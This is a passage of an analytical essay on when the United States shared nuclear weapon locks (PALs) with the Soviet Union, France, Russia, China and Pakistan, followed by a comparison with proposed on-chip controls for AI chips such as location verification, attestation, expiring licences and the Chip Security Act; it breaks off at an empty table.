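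Events since 2007 partly support this reply. In 2011 Pakistan, fearing a sudden Indian attack, introduced the Nasr missile without American locks. The Nasr has a range of about 60 kilometres and is meant for use against invading Indian troops, so commanders would have to move it close to the fighting. Withholding the locks therefore did not stop Pakistan from planning for higher readiness. But in peacetime Pakistan apparently has not gone as far as the critics feared it might with locks. CISS (2026), a strategic studies centre in Islamabad, still describes Pakistan's warheads as disassembled, stored apart from their missiles and days to weeks from launch. The centre contrasts this with India, which it says now keeps some warheads mounted, so it has a reason to stress Pakistan's restraint. A delay of weeks is also hard to reconcile with Khan's account of how suddenly a war could begin.

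### Pakistan's own codes

Pakistani officials have said for years that the National Command Authority keeps central control of every weapon at all times. Pakistan is also widely believed to have developed its own coded locks. *Security of Pakistani nuclear weapons* rates Pakistan's system as less sophisticated than American PALs but reliable enough to prevent unauthorised arming or launch.

Khan gives more detail under the heading "Permissive Action Links (PALs) Equivalent". He writes that Pakistani warheads probably have codes built in at assembly, and that a weapon works only after the National Command Authority has authorised its use and the Strategic Plans Division has released the code. Two or three people must act together to carry out the order. He also thinks Pakistan is unlikely to have control technology comparable to what the United States and the Soviet Union used in the Cold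 War. Although Khan once worked for the division, he writes "likely" and "most likely" about the codes, so his account is an informed judgment rather than a description of a known device. He may be protecting secrets, or he may not know what his successors have installed.

It is also unclear who would hold any codes in a war. Khan expects the system to lean towards partial pre-delegation for dispersed weapons, with field commanders given standing instructions to follow if communications break down. The locks would restrain those commanders only if headquarters kept the codes, but then a successful strike on headquarters could leave the weapons unusable. Khan argues that if an Indian army were advancing, being able to fire the weapons would probably matter more than preventing their unauthorised use.

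The military has controlled Pakistan's nuclear programme since 1977, whoever was prime minister, and it recently reorganised the top of its command system. According to The Quint's *Pakistan Military Restructure Puts Nuclear Command Under Tight Control* (2026), a constitutional amendment of November 2025 created a National Strategic Command, and on 24 July 2026 General Syed Aamer Raza became its first commander, responsible for overseeing how the strategic forces work together. A commentary in Asia Times argues that central control remains unchanged because the prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority. That fairly describes the law, but Khan doubts that recent prime ministers had full command of nuclear questions in practice.

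### How much outsiders can check

No outsider has publicly confirmed that a Pakistani warhead contains a coded lock. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Pakistan has about 170 warheads. They are less confident in this figure than in their figures for most other nuclear states because Pakistan's government publishes so little. They depend heavily on satellite images, which can show a new launcher or a guarded bunker but not a switch inside a warhead. Even simple facts can be hard to establish. During the fighting with India in May 2025, Pakistan's prime minister reportedly convened the National Command Authority, but the defence minister later claimed the meeting had never happened.

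American judgments have also changed. In 2018 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Pakistan was improving its nuclear security, and the agency has not publicly expressed concern since. But President Joe Biden called Pakistan one of the most dangerous nations in the world in October 2022. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Pakistan’s Nuclear Arsenal is Becoming More Vulnerable* argues that the terrorist threat has grown, partly because al-Qaeda regained a refuge in Afghanistan after American forces withdrew. That is evidence about who might want a weapon, but little evidence of how well Pakistan guards one.

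Since 2025, American and Pakistani experts have discussed fail-safe reviews, in which a government examines its own protections against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken nuclear use. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) reports that participants at the second meeting, held online on 20 and 21 May 2026, agreed that such a review needs no treaty, negotiation or verification. The reviewers should not currently run the forces they examine, and staff who admit weaknesses should not be punished. In Pakistan, the results would stay classified and no foreigners would take part. This form of cooperation avoids most of the old obstacles, because it gives Americans no reason to ask for warhead designs and does not require Pakistan to accept foreign hardware.

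Other countries learn almost nothing about the result of a secret review. The Pakistani analyst Syed Ali Zia Jaffery, in *Failsafe Reviews* (2026), believes that such reviews could reassure foreign governments, but that each state should decide whether to publish its findings. The United States has kept the findings of its own 2022–2024 review secret because, according to NTI, the Biden administration did not want other states to think they would have to publish theirs. A secret review may well lead Pakistan to fix a weak lock, but India and the United States would have to take Pakistan's word that the lock exists.

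## Which conditions made sharing acceptable

As far as the public record shows, the United States did not put a lock into another state's warhead in any of the five cases. The cases differ more in what it shared and how close the help came to the weapon than in whether it shared anything.

| | Soviet Union, 1961–63 | France, 1970s | Russia, 1991–2013 | China, 1990–99 | Pakistan, 1998–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
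| Level of sharing | Existence and principle of the lock | Principle of the lock, and perhaps comments on French warhead designs | Hardware and methods for use outside the warhead, no lock | Methods for guarding and counting nuclear material, nothing on locks | Hardware and training for guarding sites, no lock |
| Complexity of the device | Simple lock | Lock simple in principle, warhead work complex | From armoured blankets to inventory software | Advanced locks complex | Fences simple, locks and sensing devices complex |
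| Earlier technical contact | Slight, at scientists' conferences | Slight, after France broke off safety talks in the 1960s | Joint measurement of nuclear tests in 1988 | Visits to weapons sites, with joint projects only from 1997 | None known between weapons engineers |
| Recipient's legal status | Nuclear power, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed | Met the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state | Nuclear-weapon state | Nuclear-weapon state | Non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty |
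| Main American fear | Soviet missiles at higher readiness | Breaking American law and looking insincere about the treaty | Helping to manage weapons that were ready to fire | Espionage and loss of warhead designs | Breaking the treaty and rewarding a new nuclear state |
| Main fear of the recipient | Probably admitting that its weapons lacked locks | Dependence on foreign technology | Back doors and exposure of its sites | Probably exposing weak points in a small force | A kill switch and exposure of its weapons |
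| Outcome | Soviet locks appeared later, link unproven | Talks took place, effect on French locks unknown | Inventory system at 42 sites, monitors that both sides tested | No lock, and China ended the programme in 1999 | Almost $100 million of aid, no American lock |

### Costs and benefits for the supplier

A government that helps a rival control its nuclear weapons lowers the chance of an explosion that nobody ordered, which other governments might mistake for an attack. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) lists the drawbacks that earlier scholars weighed against this benefit. The aid may look like approval of the recipient's bomb and encourage other states to build their own. The recipient may feel safe enough to keep its weapons readier for use. Officials who approve the aid may also suffer politically.

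Steven Miller of Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs argued in 1993 that any US transfer of nuclear weapons technology, or even information about it, to a state that got the bomb after 1967 would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, "even if inspired purely by concerns about safety and security". Four American officers on a Harvard fellowship quote and dispute this passage in *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, 1996). They think the treaty forbids help with control that makes nuclear weapons easier to use, but allows help that prevents their use. A lock is hard to classify this way because it prevents unauthorized use, but generals who trust it may give weapons to units that would otherwise never have held them.

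Frketic and colleagues also doubt that aid encourages other states to build a bomb. A weapons programme takes enormous resources, so a government commits to one long before anybody might offer it locks. This argument is convincing for the state that receives the help, but a little less so for a government that is still deciding and might count on American help later, though that help would cover only a small part of what a bomb costs.

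The officers also warn that a third state may take the aid as a hostile act. Before giving Pakistan locks, for example, the United States would have had to consider India's reaction. The officers hope that aid will give Washington influence it could later use to slow or reverse the recipient's weapons programme. The Pakistani case gives little support for this hope, because Pakistan took the American money and went on building warheads and new missiles to carry them.

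A lock's value to the supplier depends on how the recipient would use it. Reliable data on this were scarce, so Peter Feaver, who named the always/never dilemma, worked from general principles in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992). Scholars have since sorted nuclear states by whether they care more about being able to fire or about preventing misuse, and by whether their leaders keep the decision to fire or delegate it. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* warns that some states may change their arrangements as a crisis unfolds. If a government would hand out its codes on the first day of a crisis, a lock gives it little protection, and the supplier gains little in return for the political trouble.

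### Condemn, strike or assist

Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, use a series of formal models to analyse the supplier's choice. When a state defies the non-proliferation rules, the United States can uphold them by denying the state materials and help in the hope that it gives up its weapons, attack to stop it becoming a nuclear power, or concede that prevention has failed and help make the arsenal safe. But a state that builds weapons without access to critical materials is more likely to end up with unsafe ones.

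In the models, the best option depends partly on American preferences. A purist government wants above all to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, while a pragmatist one gives more weight to the safety of existing arsenals. The best option also depends on the other state's size, friendliness to the United States and tolerance of risk, and on how far its nuclear programme has got, from the years before it has a weapon to full deployment.

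A purist and a pragmatist can accept the same facts and still disagree, as these invented numbers show. Suppose both count an accidental or unauthorised explosion as a loss of 100 points, and American help would cut the chance of one over the life of an arsenal from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. That reduction is worth 6 points. Suppose the help also raises the chance of one more state building a bomb by 5 percentage points. A purist who counts a new nuclear state as a loss of 200 points expects to lose 10 points this way, so he refuses to help. A pragmatist who counts it as a loss of 40 points expects to lose only 2, so he helps.

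Attacking a state's nuclear programme becomes less attractive as the programme advances. A successful attack may delay the bomb by years if the state doesn't yet have one, but attacking a fully deployed force may bring nuclear retaliation. The longer Washington waits, the more its realistic options narrow to giving help or denying it.

Feaver and Niou treat a small enemy such as North Korea as a special case. They model it as a signalling game, in which players are unsure what type of opponent they face and draw conclusions from what the opponent does. North Korea would most like the United States never to attack, whether the American government is purist or pragmatist. The United States would most like North Korea never to deploy its weapons, whatever type of state North Korea is. An early offer of locks would be risky in this game, because it would suggest that the American government was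 pragmatist and had already accepted North Korea's bomb.

This reasoning explains the Soviet and Pakistani cases fairly well. By 1962 the Soviet Union already had a large arsenal, so an American briefing could not have encouraged it to build one. A single unauthorised Soviet launch might also have started a war with the United States. Pakistan had only just tested its weapons, and other governments were watching how Washington would treat it.

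The refusal to share with China is harder to explain. By the 1990s China had owned nuclear weapons for about thirty years, so on the models' measure of progress it resembled the Soviet Union, which did get a briefing. Explaining the refusal requires adding the fear of espionage and the mood in Congress after the Tiananmen killings. Both were real, but the cost-benefit explanation is hard to disprove if its supporters can add another drawback whenever a government refuses to share.

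### Trust between engineers

Ding argues that motives don't fully explain sharing, because a government that wants to share a device may be unable to. An official can explain a simple lock in a speech, but engineers have to fit a complex one to a particular warhead. Much of what they need is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together rather than through documents. But people who work together on warheads may give away secrets. Engineers who have already worked together for years know better what they can ask and how to answer without revealing a design, and each side has some reason to trust the other's motives.

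He therefore expects that governments can share simple devices after very little contact, but complex ones only where their scientists already cooperate closely. He tests this on four cases, using interviews and archives. The United States shared basic devices with the Soviet Union in 1961–63 and complex ones with Russia in 1994–2007, but withheld complex ones from China in 1990–99 and Pakistan in 1998–2003.

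All four cases fit the theory if we accept Ding's labels, and some details also support its proposed mechanism. The joint test of 1988 had given Soviet and American scientists experience in working together without revealing secrets, experience that American and Pakistani engineers never had.

However, the word "complex" covers different things in different cases. American and Russian engineers exchanged container monitors and inventory software, all of it used outside the warhead. The technology that the United States withheld from China and Pakistan included locks and environmental sensing devices that belong inside the warhead. No published evidence suggests that the United States would have given Russia an advanced PAL either, and it gave China and Pakistan some of the same kind of help outside the warhead that it gave Russia. The difference, which is narrower than the labels imply, is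 that American and Russian specialists talked in detail about how to handle and dismantle warheads, while no such talks took place with China or Pakistan.

The theory also does not explain why Pakistan got no general briefing on simple locks. Such a briefing should require little trust, and Pakistani officials said it was all they wanted.

Both explanations leave out the recipient, who may not want the technology even when the supplier is willing to share it and has engineers who could do so. Frketic and colleagues report strong evidence that the Americans demonstrated PALs to the British, their closest nuclear partner, who chose not to adopt them. They also quote the political scientist Dan Caldwell on the talks that led to the 1971 agreement on accidental war. Sidney Graybeal, one of the American negotiators, told Caldwell that the United States had been prepared to give the Soviet side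 more information about PALs, but the Soviet representatives showed no interest.

### France as a further test

France is not among Ding's four main cases, so he did not choose his theory to fit it. In 1965 a government committee chaired by Roswell Gilpatric recommended that the United States consider helping Britain, France and the Soviet Union with safety devices for their weapons, and with a second kind of device whose name censors removed from the published text. Caldwell thinks the missing word was probably PAL, because a committee member remembered a discussion of giving PALs to other nuclear states. The recommendation did not include China, which had first tested a bomb in October 1964.

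The idea of sharing with France went nowhere for about six years, until Nixon dropped Johnson's policy of refusal. The engineers had not grown any closer in the meantime. Ding quotes John Morse, a former Pentagon official responsible for NATO affairs, who wrote about the safety talks in 1971, "I find it hard to understand why we have not pressed this matter before." The cost-benefit explanation is that safety alone had not outweighed the political objections to a French nuclear force, and that those objections had weakened under Nixon.

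The talks on locks are consistent with Ding's theory, because the Americans planned to explain only principles, which the theory says requires little earlier contact. Help with French warheads is a harder test of the theory. Advice on a trigger depends heavily on tacit knowledge, and the French asked for it about a year after the safety talks began. Ding's theory implies that this was probably too soon, and the advice did come slowly, if at all. But the documents suggest that Kissinger's political bargaining caused the delay, and they contain no sign that he worried about whether the engineers could work together.

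### Whether politics came before the engineers

Friendlier political relations could explain both the technical contacts and the sharing, in which case the contacts themselves might have had no effect. The order of events in several cases supports this explanation. Hecker writes that the United States and China began cooperating on science after the political opening of the early 1970s. The French talks followed a decision by two presidents, and American and Soviet scientists could hardly have visited each other's test sites in 1988 without their leaders' consent.

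Once scientists know each other, though, their contacts can lead to cooperation that no politician planned. The American and Russian laboratories began their joint work on warhead security while Washington was still deciding whether to allow it. The workshops that Stanford University began holding with Chinese weapons experts in 2014 grew out of long relationships between American and Chinese scientists, as Brandt and Hecker point out, although the two countries' weapons laboratories had had no official contact for fifteen years.

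A comparison of warmth without contact and contact without warmth is more informative than the order of events:

- The Soviet Union in 1962 had neither warmth nor much contact, and learned the principle of the lock.
- Pakistan after 2001 was a partner against al-Qaeda but had no working relationship between weapons engineers. It received fences, detectors and training.
- China in the late 1990s had growing contact in a worsening political climate. Its cooperation stayed with nuclear material and then stopped.
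- Russia in the mid-1990s had both. It had the only exchange of the five that dealt in any depth with the handling of warheads, and that exchange faded as relations cooled, though the friendships remained.

Sharing simple information seems to require neither condition, while detailed work on warheads probably requires both. Political hostility can also end cooperation that engineers on both sides would like to continue. NTI blames strategic competition for the breakdown of official American–Chinese work on nuclear security.

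The collapse of the Soviet Union frightened Washington and gave Russian institutes a strong reason to want American contracts. This probably explains the scale of the money and why Congress approved it, but not the whole Russian case. Fear for Pakistan's nuclear arsenal led to a different result, with Americans paying for guards and fences but never getting as far as discussing warheads in detail. Without the joint test of 1988, Russia would probably still have received blankets, railway cars and fences, but its engineers would have been much less likely to tell American visitors how they took their weapons apart.

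China had no such collapse, but its cooperation with the United States on nuclear security lasted nearly as long as Russia's, according to the Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation*, though it was more limited. Long cooperation therefore does not require a national collapse, but a collapse may help explain why the Russian programme went so much deeper.

### What five cases can prove

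Five conditions might matter: political warmth, earlier contact, a simple device, the right legal status and a recipient that wants help. If each is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. The conditions also tend to occur together. Pakistan lacked the right legal status, had no earlier contact and distrusted the supplier, so we cannot tell from its case which of these prevented the locks from being shared.

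China was a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty and got no help with locks, so legal status is not enough to get help. The Soviet Union was America's main enemy when McNaughton spoke, so friendship is not necessary for sharing a principle. These conclusions are safer than any claim about what caused a government to share, because a single case can disprove a general rule.

The cases are also not independent of one another. McNaughton's speech made the principle public, which changed what later recipients could ask for. The uproar in 1999 over Chinese espionage may have made American officials more cautious about Pakistan. All five cases also involve the same supplier, the United States, which is bound by the Atomic Energy Act and has a powerful Congress. A government that answers to no legislature might share more freely, or might see no reason to share at all.

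The public record can understate how much sharing took place, because a transfer that both governments kept secret looks the same in it as a refusal. American help for France, for example, may have gone further than the documents show.

It is also unclear whether sharing worked. Frketic and colleagues call past American assistance successful because no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident or without authorization. But none has gone off in China or Pakistan either, where the United States withheld its locks. They also report that Tolubko, the Soviet missile commander, acknowledged in the 1980s that the Soviets had received the early American information. His statement is good evidence that they received it, but it does not show that Soviet designers used it.

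### When a lock increases the danger

A supplier also has to consider how a lock might change the recipient's behavior. In Caldwell's account, Kennedy's officials thought the Soviet Union had kept its missile forces below full alert during the Cuban crisis partly because its leaders lacked confidence in their own controls. If the officials were right, a state that received a good lock might be more willing to put its missiles on full alert.

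In an example with invented numbers, a state keeps its weapons assembled for 5 per cent of the year and stores the parts separately for the rest, when nobody can fire them. A weapon kept assembled all year would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of unauthorised use, and a lock would cut this to 1 in 10,000.

| Share of the year assembled | Yearly chance without a lock | Yearly chance with a lock |
|---|---|---|
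| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 25% | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If a state without the lock keeps its weapons assembled for 5 per cent of the year, the yearly chance of unauthorised use is 1 in 20,000. Adding the lock makes unauthorised use ten times less likely if the state changes nothing else. But if the state trusts the lock and keeps its weapons assembled for half the year, the chance returns to 1 in 20,000, and if it keeps them assembled for longer, the chance is higher than it was without the lock.

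The lock's benefit is gone once the share of the year that the weapons spend assembled has grown by the same factor as the lock cuts the risk. Here that factor is 10, so a state that used to have its weapons assembled 5 per cent of the time would lose the whole benefit at 50 per cent, and one that started at 1 per cent would lose it at 10 per cent. A state that started above 10 per cent could never lose all of it, because weapons cannot be assembled for more than the whole year. Giving a lock is therefore safer when the recipient's weapons already stand ready than when it keeps them in pieces, as Pakistan reportedly does.

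Two changes to the example make the lock look worse. If commanders receive the codes early in a crisis, the lock may only halve the risk, and the break-even point falls to 10 per cent. The other change is to include the danger of an attack ordered on a false warning, which a lock does not reduce. Suppose that this adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk for a weapon that stands assembled all year. The total risk is then 11 in 10,000 without the lock and 2 in 10,000 with it, and the break-even point is 5 per cent times 11/2, or 27.5 per cent.

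The example also assumes that the lock causes the extra readiness. If the state would have assembled its weapons in a crisis anyway, as Khan expects of Pakistan, the lock always helps.

### The conditions in order of evidence

The cases support the following conditions, with the best-supported first.

1. **Neither side has to reveal a warhead design.** This fits almost everything that the United States demonstrably shared in all five cases, from the speech in Michigan to the fences in Pakistan. Advice on French warheads, if the French received it, is the main exception.
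2. **The recipient can build the device itself, or at least examine it thoroughly.** The Soviet Union made its own locks. Russia designed its own container monitor and accepted American software only after its experts had read the code, while Pakistan feared a kill switch in any lock it had not made. A capable recipient needs only the idea, so the supplier gives away less as well. Ability is not enough on its own, since Chinese engineers could surely have built a simple lock, and Washington still turned their request down.
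3. **Leaders in the supplier state approve the help and can defend it in public.** Nixon's decision opened the talks with France, and a congressional report did much to end the work with China. The evidence is better for the power of politics to stop cooperation than for its power to start it, because the American and Russian laboratories moved ahead of their governments.
4. **The engineers have worked together before.** This probably matters a great deal for detailed work on warheads and very little for general principles. But Russia is the only clear example of such detailed work, and the political climate was unusually good at the time.
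5. **The recipient is a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.** Only Pakistan was not, and it differed from the others in too many ways to show what the status was worth.
6. **The recipient will not keep its weapons at much higher readiness.** The example shows why a supplier should care about this. American officials worried about it in the Soviet, Russian and Pakistani cases, but they went ahead with the Soviet Union, and with Russia after receiving assurances. In Pakistan's case the legal objection would have been enough by itself.

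## Locks on AI chips, and whether a rival would accept them

A permissive action link (PAL) works because a warhead is one object in one place. The valuable part of an AI system is a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the file has the model. People who want a coded lock on AI therefore usually propose putting it on the specialised chips that developers need by the thousand to train the most advanced models.

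### Locking an object and protecting a file

A company can encrypt its weights, but it has to decrypt them to run the model, and it may run the model in many places. Suppose it keeps copies in 50 data centres, each with a 1 per cent chance per year that a thief copies the weights. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 per cent, and a single leak gives the thief the whole model. A thief who broke into one of 50 warhead stores would get only the weapons in that store, and the guards would find them missing. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner may never notice the theft, and nobody can recall the copies. Locking the weights is pointless once the developer has published them.

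Chips are much easier to control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can restrict chip sales and measure computing power. In 2023 only three companies, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States, made the most advanced processors. A government with influence over these firms and their customers could get the same function built into nearly every new advanced chip.

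A lock on a chip limits which machines can train or run a model, but a stolen model will still run on a chip without the lock. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that even if every new chip has a lock, chips already in data centres will keep working for years without one.

Two American research institutes, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND, studied these on-chip mechanisms in 2024. The CNAS researchers estimated that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the full set, and that enough of the new chips would come into use four years after that, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Ansari, who reviewed 20 mechanisms in April 2026, found that the ones a treaty would need most were still the least developed.

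### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is meant to catch smuggling. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and smugglers often buy them legally in a third country and ship them on. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a check that uses the time a signal takes to travel:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key.
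2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message.
3. The chip signs a reply with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures the delay.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply is less informative, because the chip may be far away or the network congested.

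The manufacturer would install the keys and run the servers, and the American export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, could ask for checks. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little for a company like Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. The check does not stop anyone from using a smuggled chip and cannot find one that is still in a crate, and a sophisticated smuggler may be able to defeat it. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want to combine it with inspections.

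Researchers have demonstrated a rudimentary version on Nvidia's H100 chip. Avellar and Grunewald think governments could introduce such checks in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years. The estimates may differ because a treaty between rivals needs a more reliable check than an export agency that only wants to make smuggling harder.

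Nvidia has a product that works partly on this principle. In December 2025 it presented software that customers install themselves, which estimates a chip's location from network delays and data the chip reports about itself. The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

### Proving what a chip is running

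Remote attestation lets a chip produce evidence of what software it has loaded. The manufacturer burns a secret key into the chip at the factory. When the chip starts, it accepts only basic software that carries the manufacturer's signature. On request, it signs a report of its state, and the person who asked can check the signature.

Nvidia's H100 already supports attestation, mainly for customers who rent chips in the cloud and do not want the cloud company to read their data. Under an agreement between states, a developer could use it to show that a training run had stayed below an agreed size, or that a model had gone through a specified safety test, without revealing the model's weights. Attestation would make a false declaration harder, but it would not prevent a forbidden training run.

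The secret key stays inside the chip, but outsiders have to rely on the manufacturer to confirm that the key is genuine. A Chinese inspector who accepted a report from an American chip would therefore be trusting Nvidia.

The existing function is also too limited for this purpose. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, noted that it did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. The largest training runs use thousands of chips. RAND also warned that the H100's protections were designed for cloud customers and do not defend against physical attack. Ansari concludes that attestation between rival states still needs research.

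### Licences that expire

The AI control most similar to the PAL is a chip that needs a code to keep working. The chip starts with an allowance, which shrinks as it computes. Before the allowance runs out, the chip generates a random number and sends it to a licensing authority. The authority signs the number with a private key and returns it as a licence. The chip then checks the signature and renews the allowance. If no valid licence arrives, the chip stops or slows down. In a version RAND described in 2024, an unlicensed chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance, so 10,000 unlicensed chips would do the work of 100 licensed ones.

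This would make smuggled chips almost useless once their licences ran out. It could also prevent large training runs the authority had not approved. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that a national regulator or a treaty body should issue the licences.

James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) gives a detailed design. He would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a circuit the chip needs. One block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks take 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave enough room for protection against physical attack.

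The chip contains only a public key, which can check a licence but cannot create one, so taking the chip apart gives a thief no useful code. Anyone who stole the authority's private key, however, could license every chip that accepts it, whereas the code for one American warhead need not open any other.

No working AI chip of this kind is publicly known. Intel sells processors with features that customers can pay to switch on, so licences can control chips commercially, but a lock on a rival's AI chips would have to withstand a hostile government with its own laboratories.

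### Guarantees that both sides could inspect

Petrie and colleagues propose a more flexible system for states that do not trust each other. They would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor can read everything that goes in and out, but it encrypts and signs what it sends. It could confirm, for example, that a model took less than an agreed amount of computing to train, without revealing the exact amount.

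The parties could also program the processor to enforce rules, such as refusing training runs above a certain size, or letting a model's weights leave the chip only in a form that certain other chips can decrypt. Under the second rule, a thief who copied the weights could not use them without one of the approved chips. But if one unencrypted copy got out, that protection would be permanently lost.

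The designers leave open who would set the rules, which could be the chip's owner alone or a group of states that have to agree. In the strictest version, several governments would have to approve a large training run before it could start, much as two officers have to turn their keys to launch a missile. Ansari rates such joint control as speculative, since nobody has built a prototype or decided what happens when one government fails to answer.

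If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and it can also blow tiny fuses that destroy the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that this destructive response is unnecessary if states only want to check each other's declarations. The enclosure then only has to show signs of tampering, so that nobody can interfere with many chips unnoticed. Chips that must obey a rule in future need the destructive response, because otherwise an owner who broke the agreement would get a working chip.

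All of this is still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

They want the whole design to be open source, so that every party can examine it. They would also keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. This partly addresses the fear of a hidden kill switch. But they also suggest that the chip stop working unless it receives a software update about every three months. Whoever signs the updates could then disable the chips by withholding one, and everyone would know it. Inspecting the design does not remove that power, so the states would have to share it.

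An open design also does not prove that the factory followed it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore discusses overseeing production. It considers whether states should verify an existing design, develop a new one together, or use duplicate designs from different parties.

### The dispute over the H20

China's reaction to the H20, a less advanced Nvidia chip, gives some idea of how it might receive a chip with a lock, although no one has shown that the H20 had one. In summer 2025 the Trump administration reversed an effective ban on selling the H20 to China. At the time, members of Congress were promoting a bill to require location verification on exported chips, and in July the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore the idea.

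On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain back doors, hidden functions that could let a manufacturer control a device or collect data. It suggested that people in sensitive posts could use Chinese chips instead.

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of the H20 and submit evidence. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for "tracking and positioning" functions on exported chips, and that American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking, positioning and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. It did not describe any actual fault in an H20.

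Nvidia replied the same evening. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Nvidia's chips had no back doors and gave nobody remote access or control. In August, Nvidia went further in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It also rejected proposals to build such controls in future, so it was arguing with Washington as much as with Beijing.

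Nvidia had reason to take the summons seriously, although it was neither a penalty nor a formal security review. In 2023 the American memory chip company Micron failed such a review, and some Chinese firms had to remove its products. On 12 August 2025 Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Beijing had been urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

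The public record does not show whether Chinese officials believed that the H20 had a back door. The suspicion was convenient for a government that wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. But it was also reasonable to distrust an American supplier when American politicians were openly discussing how to track its products. Nvidia could not settle the matter with a denial, because a company with a secret back door would have denied it too. Pakistani officials had the same worry about American warhead locks.

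### The Chip Security Act

The bill the Chinese regulator had in mind is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill would require the Commerce Department to mandate location verification for advanced chips, and manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion. The department would also study further safeguards against misuse and theft. The reported provisions do not include an off-switch, though a Chinese official might expect the study to recommend one.

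By November the Senate had put the bill into its version of the annual defence act. The Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers but not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Press reports linking Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese spy gave the bill new momentum. The Chinese foreign ministry called the spying allegations unfounded, but the newspaper doesn't report any comment by the ministry on the bill.

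Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December 2026 the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence package. Congress still had to pass the package before the Act could become law. This version would require either location tracking of exported chips or some way of monitoring inventories that can prevent diversion to countries such as China.

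Nvidia had already moved in the same direction. In November it reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence tool if they wanted official partner status. On 30 November it announced that it would extend the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and will support audits by the American government. Nvidia also plans physical inspections.

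In 2025 Nvidia defended optional, user-controlled software as the acceptable alternative to hardwired switches. Neoclouds still install the software themselves, but Nvidia will no longer keep them as customers if they refuse. Nvidia says the software contains no kill switch.

Other measures would leave fewer American chips in China to lock. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence package, would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. On 17 November the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Nvidia has also stopped selling China the H200, the best chip it was still allowed to export there. The new tracking rules therefore apply mostly to companies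 in third countries, and Washington does not need Beijing's consent to impose them.

### How a chip lock differs from a warhead lock

China's consent would matter for a licence on chips inside China, or for a guarantee that both countries put on their own chips. The table compares these two with the PAL and the location check.

| | PAL on a warhead | Location check on an exported chip | Licence controlled by the supplier's government | Guarantee under an agreement |
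|---|---|---|---|---|
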